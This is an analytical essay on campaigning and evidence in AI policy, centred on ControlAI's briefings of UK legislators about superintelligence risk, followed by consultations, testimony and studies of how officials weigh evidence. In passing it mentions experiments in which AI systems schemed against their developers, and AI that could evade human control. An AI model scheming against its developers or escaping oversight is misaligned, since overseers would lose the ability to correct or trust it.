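The campaign group ControlAI asked legislators to take a public position. It wants to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks, because it believes such systems could cause human extinction. In late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament, its staff began offering briefings to members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

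In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez described the 45-minute meetings in May 2025. She leads ControlAI's work with parliamentarians and gave most of the briefings with a colleague. She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. An MP typically had three to five staff, most of them busy with constituency work.

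She did not begin by arguing that AI could kill everyone, because she thought few members would take her word for it. Instead, she showed them a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and let them read the list of scientists and company leaders who had signed it. She then explained that developers do not program an AI system's abilities line by line and understand little of what happens inside it. Her other material included:

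- experiments in which AI systems schemed against their developers' intentions
- comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before people use them
- recent press articles, which members often asked to keep
- a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of respondents supported making developers prove that systems are safe before release

These briefings were one-sided. A list of eminent people who are worried doesn't show how many equally qualified people are not, or how likely the worried ones think extinction is. García Martínez did prepare answers to objections, but members heard both sides of the argument from the same advocate. If a member suggested that company leaders were exaggerating the danger to attract investment, she replied that independent scientists shared their concern and that some employees had risked valuable shares to speak out.

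The briefings may still have made the information members received more balanced overall. Several parliamentarians and staff told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and ministers meet those companies far more often than they meet ControlAI. A member who had heard only from industry would have a more even mix of arguments after meeting ControlAI, but one who had heard from nobody would have only ControlAI's arguments.

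### The case for being direct

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, written in early 2026, ControlAI's García Martínez argues that lawmakers and their small teams have so little time that they won't search for technical papers, so someone has to explain the risk to them in person. She also thinks advocates should tell every party the same thing, because politicians who later discover that the message was softened for them have a reason to distrust the messenger and never had a chance to consider the real concern.

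When ControlAI first showed its own statement to staff and MPs, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it. This is strong evidence that the prediction was wrong, but much weaker evidence that direct wording works better than softer wording, because ControlAI did not try both. A milder statement might have attracted more signatories but committed them to less.

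The statement itself commits its signatories to less than a summary might suggest. The first of its four sentences reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, which a signatory can accept without agreeing with them. The next two say that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, while superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". The last urges the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

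That promise came from the Labour Party's election manifesto (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). A Labour MP could therefore sign the statement because her party backed the promise, without changing her view of AI. The statement doesn't mention a ban.

### How many signed?

The number of signatures grew quickly in 2025, as ControlAI, its collaborators and journalists reported.

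| Date | Meetings held so far | Signatories | Share signing after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed | About 24, if one in three signed | About 33% |
| December 2025 | Not stated | Over 100 | Not stated |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, 14 of them with staff only | Over 100 | Not stated |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 | 125 | About 48.5% |

The December figure comes from City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The May 2026 figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Of the 125 signatories, 93 were in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the other legislatures.

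The 48.5% rate excludes people who already supported the campaign before their meeting and people who signed without one. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 160 meetings, about 78 people signed after a briefing. The other 47, more than a third of the total, would have signed without a briefing or before it started. The number who signed after a briefing could be lower, because some meetings were with staff or were follow-ups.

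Briefings also seem to have become more successful. If 24 of the first 70 (34%) led to a signature, about 54 of the next 90 (60%) did. García Martínez attributes the change to growing support among colleagues. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because they had nobody to follow. Once there were 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing colleagues, and other members found it easier to join.

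ControlAI's campaign gained signatures more slowly after December 2025, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". It gained about 11 a month between mid-May and December 2025, and no more than about five a month from then until May 2026. On 30 July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125. ControlAI may have run out of parliamentarians who were easy to persuade, or shifted its effort from collecting signatures to parliamentary debates and legislation.

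### Would they have signed anyway?

ControlAI had no control group, so its 48.5% conversion rate doesn't show how much the briefings raised support. Nobody knows how many of the same people would have signed if simply asked. If 30% would have, the briefings increased signatures by 18.5 percentage points, or about 30 people in 160 meetings rather than 78.

Members also chose whether to accept a meeting, and those who did were probably more curious or concerned than those who ignored the email. García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, but later found that writing to others worked better than she had expected. Her figures don't include the number of members ControlAI contacted, so they can't be used to estimate how the briefings would have affected a typical member.

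The signatures are harder to interpret when support spreads between colleagues. Zelizer found that briefing one legislator could influence an officemate nearly as much as the legislator who was briefed. If the same happened in Westminster, counting only members who signed after their own briefing would miss some of the campaign's effect. But a member who signed because she trusted a colleague may never have weighed the arguments about AI. The earliest supporters had no colleagues to copy, but they were also the members most likely to be interested already, so their signatures may not show that the arguments persuaded them either.

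Voters also contributed by writing to their representatives through ControlAI's email tool, and ControlAI credits its support partly to the thousands of messages they sent. The assessment by lgonza and a co-author attributes only about five to ten supporters directly to these emails. But an email could also make an MP more willing to accept a briefing, and the signature would then be credited to the briefing.

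Parliamentarians also heard warnings from sources other than ControlAI. In December 2025, an MP opening a debate on AI thanked two members of PauseAI, another campaign group, for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). News about AI was changing at the same time, and García Martínez accepts that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development made some parliamentarians take the subject more seriously.

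The briefings probably caused some of the signatures. Many members had apparently never considered the issue, the statement was specific to ControlAI's campaign, and roughly half of those who had not already supported it signed after a meeting. It would be surprising if all the signers had been about to back such a statement unprompted. However, the effect of hearing the arguments can't be separated from the effects of seeing famous names, reading a poll, meeting a likeable advocate or receiving a direct request. There is also no evidence on how many members would have signed after hearing an equally good case against the campaign.

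### Was the campaign unusually fast?

A campaign without a control group can be judged against other campaigns. An assessment by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns and describes it as among the fastest and most efficient they found. They argue that ControlAI deserves more funding, and disclose that some of its staff founded Torchbearer Community and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

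Their own figures give a less clear result. The table shows yearly rates for ControlAI and the three comparison campaigns with the most similar data. Zero Hour campaigned for a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge for a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask for a climate change law.

| Campaign | Parliamentarians recruited per year | MPs recruited per year | Parliamentarians per year for each staff member working on Parliament |
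|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | 35 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI recruited MPs about as quickly as Zero Hour and less than half as quickly as the People's Pledge. Its rate is higher if peers and members of the other legislatures are included, but the People's Pledge figure covers only MPs. ControlAI's rate also depends on when its campaign began. The assessment counts 16 months from December 2024, which gives a rate of 94 a year. García Martínez dates the first meetings to September 2024, which would reduce the rate to 75.

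ControlAI had some disadvantages. Politicians already knew the subjects of the other three campaigns well, and the People's Pledge had experienced political insiders and a sympathetic press. The comparison campaigns were also relatively successful, so matching them is impressive. However, Zero Hour asked members to back a specific bill and ControlAI's statement named none, yet lgonza and the co-author rate the two requests as equally demanding. Other researchers could reasonably have rated ControlAI's lower.

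How quickly a campaign grows is also weak evidence of why it grew. Its briefings may be persuasive, its subject may be in the news, or its statement may be easy to sign.

### From a statement to a bill

After signing, supporters soon began to act in Parliament. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates in which members raised the dangers of superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the one on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with advice from ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

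Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, written by ControlAI, on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule. This rule lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can bypass or disable the authorities. Offenders could face large fines or prison. The government would also have to monitor and restrict technology that could lead to such systems, and seek an international ban.

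Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and members of several parties. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement.

This letter is better evidence of a position than the earlier statement, because its signatories backed a specific bill and publicly disagreed with the government. It had fewer signatories than the statement, which 93 Westminster parliamentarians had signed by May. Some of those 93 may support regulation but not a ban, and others may not have seen the letter in time.

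It is hard to credit the briefings alone, because recent events had also given members who had never met ControlAI new reasons to worry. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. On 9 September, two days before the date on the letter, MPs questioned Burnham about a warning from Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Darren Jones, a former minister, responded by calling for a treaty on safe development, though he opposed a ban on innovation.

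Sobel had already argued for a ban in LabourList in December 2025, nine months before he introduced the bill. His case shows that ControlAI could help a willing MP turn a concern into draft legislation, but it doesn't show whether ControlAI's briefings created that concern.

### What the government and critics reply

Ministers have mostly accepted that advanced AI is risky but resisted ControlAI's remedy. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that AI was already regulated. Lord Leong, speaking for the government in the Lords, promised to legislate where necessary, but carefully and "without stifling innovation", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). The government later rejected the emergency "kill switch". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a power would work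 only if countries agreed on when and how to use it.

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government said that a ban was not the right approach. It was considering narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Such bills rarely become law without government support. The second reading of Sobel's bill, its first full debate, was listed twelfth for 13 November (UK Parliament, 2026), and Parliament seldom has time for bills so far down the list.

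A more hostile article on the American conservative website RedState, *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), attacks ControlAI for writing the British bill and advising on a similar American one, and presents fear of AI as a pretext for government control. Who wrote a bill matters for balance if the same group also gave the bill's supporters their evidence and polling, though it doesn't determine whether the bill is good.

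RedState also asks who would enforce a worldwide ban, which is a stronger objection. Sobel's bill could require Britain to seek an agreement but could not make other countries accept one. In September, President Trump dismissed the need for international guardrails. So a member who agreed with everything in a ControlAI briefing could vote against the bill because she thought it would drive research abroad without making anyone safer.

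On 30 November, Burnham moved closer to the campaign's position. He told a committee of MPs that the world was near a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human control. He promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. His position partly matches what the 70 parliamentarians had requested, but he proposed common guardrails instead of endorsing their proposed ban.

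10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's concern to a letter from the government's AI Security Institute about the growing risks and to conversations with the leaders of AI companies. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) adds that attackers using AI tools had just forced a government department to take services offline. Pressure from Parliament may have made it easier for him to act, but he might well have made the same speech without it. The speech is therefore weak evidence that ControlAI's briefings changed government policy.

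### Hearings and courses

Some British legislators have heard from more than one side. During an inquiry into AI, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Google, Microsoft, Meta and the AI minister, then called for a new AI bill. Because the committee had heard from companies that the bill might restrict, its position is harder to dismiss as the product of one group's briefing.

The inquiry can't show that hearing both sides caused this position. Members may have favoured a new law before the hearings, and the committee chose its own witnesses. The committee also considered AI's effects on human rights, a much wider subject than extinction, so its members could agree on the need for a law while disagreeing with ControlAI about superintelligence.

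Courses can also inform legislators and, especially, the staff who prepare their material. Stanford University, for example, has run a boot camp on AI for congressional staff since 2022. A course can include speakers who disagree and leave time for questions that a 45-minute briefing can't cover. But staff apply to attend, so attendees probably already take more interest in AI than their colleagues.

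If a course has more suitable applicants than places, its organisers could choose participants by lottery and later compare them with the applicants who were not chosen. Measuring only what participants learned about AI would not show whether the course affected policy. A staff member might return better able to explain the risks, or to find flaws in a bill meant to reduce them. The organisers would also need to record what staff advised their legislators to do and whether the legislators followed that advice.

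## Who selects the information that reaches ministers and agencies?

Ministers often decide whether a government proposes an AI law, and agency officials write many of the detailed rules that companies must follow. Much of what they hear from outside government comes from people who ask for a meeting, answer a consultation or testify at a hearing. In the Edinburgh experiment, researchers prepared equal numbers of tested arguments for each side, but none of these channels works that way.

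### Who meets British ministers about AI?

The British government publishes lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. lgonza and a co-author searched the lists for October 2024 to December 2025 and counted 530 meetings about AI. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), about five a week. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI division, DeepMind, had 37 meetings, while all non-industry voices combined had 28.

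The compilers, who collaborate with ControlAI, used the count to show what its campaign faced. If the ratio refers to meetings, the 28 with non-industry voices would mean about 244 with industry, leaving about 42 of the 314 in neither category. Even if all 42 were with non-industry voices, industry would still have had about 3.5 times as many meetings.

Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an independent count by journalists, supports the broad picture. It found 161 meetings between the government and technology representatives from July to December 2024, about six a week. Ministers held 90 of them with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and 24 with two lobby groups. The other 47 were between senior officials and the same five companies. These figures can't confirm the 8.7-to-1 ratio, because they cover only the technology industry and include meetings on subjects other than AI.

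The official lists show who had access to ministers but little about what anyone said. DSIT (2025) recorded that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft on 6 January 2025, Google the next day and Amazon the day after. Each meeting's stated purpose was to discuss the objectives of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's strategy for expanding the use of AI. DSIT (2025) released only some of the further detail requested about several of Kyle's earlier meetings. The lists also omit informal contacts and meetings with ministers' political advisers.

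Companies that meet ministers can also disagree with each other about regulation. DSIT (2026) lists an October 2025 meeting about AI and copyright between Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and Universal Music Group. Music companies and AI developers often want opposite rules on copyright.

Frequent meetings between a government and AI companies are weak evidence that the companies changed its policy. The government would probably meet them often if they had talked it out of regulating AI, but also if it already opposed regulation and wanted them to build data centres. If frequent meetings were 90% likely in the first case and 60% likely in the second, they would be only 1.5 times as likely in the first. It would be better evidence if a minister dropped a planned rule soon after a company asked her to, especially if she had no other reason to drop it.

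Ministers also hear from their own officials, whose advice doesn't appear in lists of outside meetings. For example, one source of Burnham's concern about AI in November 2026 was a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. But a minister who relied mainly on outside meetings would hear from the industry about nine times for every time she heard the case against its position.

### Ten thousand comments on American AI policy

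Consultations are open to people who could never get a meeting with a minister. In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. It invited responses from interested parties, including academics, industry groups, companies and state, local and tribal governments (White House, 2025). OSTP published 10,068 responses in April.

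In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used one of Google's AI models to sort the responses, then corrected some of its mistakes by hand.

| Group | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 16 | 0.2% |
| Smaller technology companies and their investors | 249 | 2.5% |
| "Civil society" | 9,318 | 92.6% |
| Off-topic, unserious or too vague | 485 | 4.8% |

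The "civil society" label is misleading because it covers large businesses outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase, and trade associations that represent technology companies, as well as individuals, universities and charities. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 comments from organisations and academics. Nearly all the other comments came from individuals.

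Carvão and colleagues also read 45 responses closely. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted national rules in place of a patchwork of state laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that speculative fears should not be a reason to burden developers. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test powerful models for national security risks. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for legally enforceable checks for bias. Many individuals were angrier and described the use of copyrighted work to train AI as theft.

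### What the final plan adopted

The White House released the 28-page plan on 23 July 2025. The table summarises IAPP's comparison of the plan with the 755 comments from organisations.

| Subject | Support in the comments | Treatment in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Very common | Included |
| Data centres and energy supply | Common | Included, with faster permits |
| Cooperation between government, companies and researchers | Most commenters | Included |
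| Action against "woke AI" | A few organisations | A top priority |
| Copyright | Numerous organisations and nearly all individuals | Absent |
| A national privacy law | Common | Absent |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organisations | Almost absent |

The number of people who raised a subject didn't decide whether it appeared in the plan, since nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright. The plan matched many of the technology companies' requests, but that doesn't show their comments were the cause. President Trump's order of January 2025 had already set a goal of American "dominance" in AI, so OSTP was asking how to reach that goal, not whether it was the right one. Some of the popular requests would probably have succeeded anyway. For example, President Biden's earlier order on AI had also covered training for workers.

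The result of such matching also depends on how the analyst sorts the comments. The plan told agencies to consider withholding some AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules. IAPP lists this among the ideas that departed from the comments' main themes. But Carvão and colleagues describe opposition to a patchwork of state laws as one of the main differences between companies and civil society. Both accounts can be right, because a request from a few powerful companies may not be a common theme among 755 organisations.

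Publishing a draft makes the effect of comments easier to see. A group of experts advising California released a draft report on advanced AI in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), summarises the feedback and explains how the group used it. Readers can compare the two versions, but they can't be sure the comments caused the changes, since the group might have made them anyway.

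*Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in three countries and links differences in who responded to how each government designed and publicised its request. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses, firms 24% and non-profits 14%. In the United States, individuals sent more than 90%. A simple count of responses would therefore give companies much more weight in Australia than in the United States, even if opinion in both countries were the same.

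### Do companies swamp regulators with evidence?

A common worry about consultations is information capture, in which companies submit so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

Businesses cited less evidence than other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses.

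Commenters of every kind cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 made 55% of these self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Officials would learn more about whether a comment draws on a wide range of evidence from its references than from the type of organisation that sent it.

These findings make it less likely that companies dominate the written evidence on AI, but they don't show who influences the rules. A company can describe its own test results without citing anything, and a long list of references can be one-sided. Tran and colleagues also left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They cite earlier research on other subjects, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

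### Who testifies before Congress?

Committees choose their witnesses, so they can make a hearing as balanced or one-sided as they want. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks who has testified at US congressional hearings on AI.

| Witnesses | 2017–18 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 37% |
| Academia | 26% | 15% |
| Government | 35% | 10% |
| Other, including civil society | 26% | 38% |

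The early percentages are based on very few witnesses, apparently 23 in total, with only three from industry. In 2025 there were 102 witnesses, about 38 of them from industry. Stanford HAI suggests that companies may appear more often because they now build most of the leading AI systems and so have relevant technical knowledge, but appearing more often also gives them more chances to shape policy.

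A witness's employer is a poor guide to what the witness will say. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach lists eight of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings under the technology industry alone, and two more under both industry and academia. One of those two, Yoshua Bengio, had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, as had another witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

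Leach argues that senators still adopted the industry's assumptions, and sometimes dropped its caveats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause, but said he didn't think one would happen.

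This is weak evidence that industry testimony changed the senators' minds, because Leach chose which quotations to present and didn't measure what senators thought before the hearings. Blumenthal may simply have been realistic about the chance of a pause. But his response shows that a committee can hear from people who want much stricter limits on AI and still treat those limits as impractical.

### Two parties, two sets of studies

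Even when policy documents draw on academic research, who is in charge can affect which research they use. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined the scientific papers cited in US congressional committee documents and by 121 left- or right-leaning think tanks. Most of the data covered the two decades before 2021.

Only 5–6% of the papers were cited by both sides, but that figure exaggerates the divide because a paper cited only once can't be cited by both. Among papers cited at least twice in congressional documents, 31% were cited by both parties, compared with the 59% that Furnas and colleagues would expect if party made no difference. For think tanks, the figures were 21% and 51%.

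The parties also work on different subjects, which could explain some of the gap. Furnas and colleagues therefore compared documents with nearly identical titles, and the gap remained about as large. In one example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank both wrote about the minimum wage. Together they cited 62 papers, but only one appeared in both reports. The left-leaning report cited several papers on how a higher minimum wage affects different groups, while the right-leaning report cited almost only research on employment. Each could have described its studies accurately and still left out much of what a legislator needed to know.

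When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents also contained an average of 196 more citations of scientific papers over the next two years. Republicans could have relied more on other kinds of evidence, but a first check of who testified at hearings didn't find that they called more witnesses from outside universities and research organisations.

Republicans might also see a file of academic papers as less balanced than Democrats would. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. Among them, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge.

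These results may apply only loosely to AI. A follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), found that computer science was among the most divided fields. The number of computer science papers cited by both sides was only 20–25% of what was expected. But computer science covers much more than AI, and the data end before ChatGPT made AI a prominent political subject. Citations also leave out material that people read but didn't use to support a document.

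### How officials respond to studies

Experiments can show how officials use evidence once they have it. In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to compare policymakers with researchers and with practitioners, such as the staff of international organisations.

In *How Do Policymakers Update*, an earlier version of the paper, participants first read about a development programme and assigned probabilities to its possible effects. They then saw results from a study and assigned probabilities again. The researchers randomly varied the size of the effect in the results and the width of its confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data. This let them test whether people respond more to good news than to bad, and whether they ignore uncertainty. In *Variance neglect*, Vivalt describes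 ignoring uncertainty as a new bias to test for.

Before they saw any results, policymakers had higher expectations of the programmes than the other two groups did. They were also more certain, although they knew less about the programmes. Confident readers have less reason to change their minds when a study's results differ from what they expected.

Suppose an official expects a rule on AI testing to cut serious incidents by 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher expects a cut of 20%, with a standard deviation of 15. Both then read a study that finds a cut of 10%, with a standard error of 10. Each should weight the study and her own estimate by 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty:

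- official: (40/5² + 10/10²) / (1/5² + 1/10²) = 34%
- researcher: (20/15² + 10/10²) / (1/15² + 1/10²) = 13%

The official moves a fifth of the way towards the study's result, and the researcher moves more than two-thirds. Both have used the study correctly, given their earlier beliefs. If the official had no good reason to be so confident, a balanced file would do little to correct her unless it also made her less sure of her first estimate.

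The wording of a file can also matter. *The Biases of Policymakers* reports experiments in which staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development answered short questions about development policy. Like other people, they avoided risks when the options were presented as gains and took more risks when the same options were presented as losses. Their prior beliefs and money already spent also influenced their answers.

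Officials could make the same mistake with an AI rule. Suppose they expect 600 serious incidents without any rule. A proven rule would reduce them to 400, while an untested one has a one-in-three chance of preventing all 600 and otherwise prevents none. Both would prevent 200 on average. Officials may prefer the proven rule if they read in their file that it "prevents 200 incidents", but may gamble on the untested one if they read that the proven rule "lets 400 incidents happen". A file can therefore contain equal numbers of arguments and still favour one option. Its author could reduce this risk by giving both descriptions.

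### Do legal duties reward weighing both sides?

Unlike legislators, agencies often have a legal duty to consider their critics' objections. An American agency making a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Companies or campaign groups can then challenge the rule in court, and judges can strike it down if the agency ignored an important objection. The AI Action Plan was advisory, so these requirements didn't apply to it.

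These duties give officials a reason to read arguments they dislike, but the reason is stronger when the critic is more likely to sue. Suppose a court is 40% likely to strike down a rule if the agency ignores a serious objection and someone sues. Ignoring a company that would sue 80% of the time then creates a 32% risk of losing the rule, while ignoring a campaign group that could afford to sue only 10% of the time creates a 4% risk. An agency with time to answer only one properly would choose the company, even if the campaign group had the better argument.

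An agency can answer an objection without accepting it. Tran and colleagues cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the decision. Some of the rejected comments may have been wrong, so a low rate of change doesn't prove that officials failed to weigh them.

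Having to give reasons can improve people's reasoning or make it worse. It led people in Edinburgh to do more to connect different perspectives, but it made Danish councillors more biased. Neither group risked being sued for poor reasoning.

Rewarding officials for finding things out may work better than making them defend a conclusion. Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019) describes a study of Ethiopian officials by Daniel Rogger and Ravi Somani, in which incentives to gather evidence before making decisions significantly reduced errors in their beliefs. But officials also need to weigh both sides, and one who knows exactly how many AI incidents have occurred could still dismiss every argument for a new rule.

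The timing of a consultation may matter for the same reason. Once an agency has published a proposal, it has a position to defend, much like the Danish councillors. It has less to defend if it asks for evidence before drafting anything, unless its political leaders have already chosen the goal, as they had with the AI Action Plan.

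## How far do the referendum findings carry over to legislatures and agencies?

The 176 people Morisi compared in Edinburgh were mostly students, and each had one vote on a yes-or-no question. A legislator deciding on AI belongs to a party, relies on staff and may face the subject again every year. Whether the findings apply to legislators depends on what produced them. The Edinburgh readers may have been easier to sway because many had not decided, some of the arguments may have been new to them, the texts gave no party cues, and one option was more uncertain than the other.

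### How many policymakers are undecided?

The largest surveys on this question cover elected officials in American counties, towns and townships. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 officials in mid-2022 and a separate sample of 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, a change about six times its standard error. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

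Over the two years combined, 64% agreed, 16% disagreed and 19% chose the neutral answer. That suggests less indecision than in Edinburgh, where 40% had not decided how to vote. But just over half of the officials said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so at least a third must have taken a side on regulation while feeling poorly informed. Such opinions may be easy to change.

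State legislators also leaned towards regulation, even before ChatGPT. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. But only about 2% replied, and offices that answer a survey about AI probably care more about it than the rest.

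The jump in support among local officials shows that their opinions could still shift quickly, but not that arguments caused the shift. Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in what officials expected AI to do to jobs, surveillance or other specific areas, although their overall view of its effects up to 2100 became much gloomier. Some officials may have heard new arguments, while others may have noticed their party taking an interest or tried ChatGPT.

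In a small experiment within the same surveys, a random group of officials read a reminder that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. All the officials then rated AI's likely effect on the country until that year. The reminder made ratings more positive by 0.12 on a scale from −2 to +2, with a standard error of 0.08, so chance could explain the difference. Because the reminder contained no argument about AI, the result is a poor guide to how officials would respond to a file of such arguments.

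### Applying the Edinburgh results to a more decided group

If undecided people respond most, the effect of reading should be smaller in a legislature where most members have made up their minds. Among Edinburgh participants who chose their own texts, the Yes share was higher than in the control group by 2.1 points for people who had definitely decided, 8.0 points for those who might change their minds and 16.7 points for those with no decision. About 30%, 30% and 40% of participants fell into these three categories. Weighting the three gaps by those shares gives the effect for a group with the same mix:

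0.30 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 8.0 + 0.40 × 16.7 = 9.7 points

Now suppose that 70% of a legislature has definitely decided, 20% might change their minds and 10% have no view:

0.70 × 2.1 + 0.20 × 8.0 + 0.10 × 16.7 = 4.7 points

The next table adds the same calculation for the balanced set, where the three gaps were 14.0, 13.9 and 16.4 points. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Mix of readers | Self-chosen texts | Balanced set |
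|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (30/30/40) | +9.7 (7.9) | +14.9 (8.1) |
| Legislature (70/20/10) | +4.7 (11.0) | +14.2 (10.5) |

The effect of self-chosen texts falls by half, while the effect of the balanced set hardly changes. Taken literally, this means that giving people a balanced set instead of letting them choose would matter more in a legislature than it did in Edinburgh, because the gap between the two effects would grow from about 5 points to 9.5.

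That conclusion is very fragile, because the 9.5-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points. The legislature row depends mainly on the people who had definitely decided, only 52 across the three groups. If two of the seven definite Yes voters in the balanced group had said No, the 14.2-point estimate would have dropped to about 7.

The calculation also assumes that legislators respond like Edinburgh participants with the same level of certainty, that they all read eight texts, and that supporting a bill is comparable to voting Yes. The first assumption is doubtful even for legislators who say they have decided. They may have made a speech, promised their party their support and voted on an earlier version of the bill, whereas a student who has definitely decided may only have told a few friends. In most legislatures, members probably wouldn't all read eight texts, since few state legislators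 opened the website that showed them their constituents' opinions.

### What happens when the arguments are no longer new?

In 2022 Danes voted on whether to end Denmark's opt-out from European Union defence cooperation. Beach, Fenger and Senninger (2025), in *Campaigns do matter*, used that campaign to test whether arguments become less persuasive as people hear more of them. They ran the same experiment twice, with 3,295 voters five to six weeks before the vote and a different 3,254 in the final week. Each participant read one of four arguments or none. The Yes and No sides each had one argument that described gains and one that described losses.

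Early in the campaign, both sides' arguments about losses moved voters in the intended direction, while their arguments about gains had little effect. In the last week, none of the four arguments had a clear effect on voters overall.

This is good evidence that a real campaign can weaken the effect of a single argument, though some effect may have survived. With about 650 people in each group, a true effect of 5 points had less than a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance. The experiment also can't show whether voters in the last week had already heard the arguments or had made up their minds.

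In Colombia, by contrast, only arguments about opportunities had raised support for the peace deal. The results could differ between places because voters respond more to arguments that are new to them. Beach and colleagues cite a British study by Goodwin and others, who found that positive arguments about the European Union moved voters more than negative ones. British voters had heard criticism of the EU for years but had rarely heard the case in its favour.

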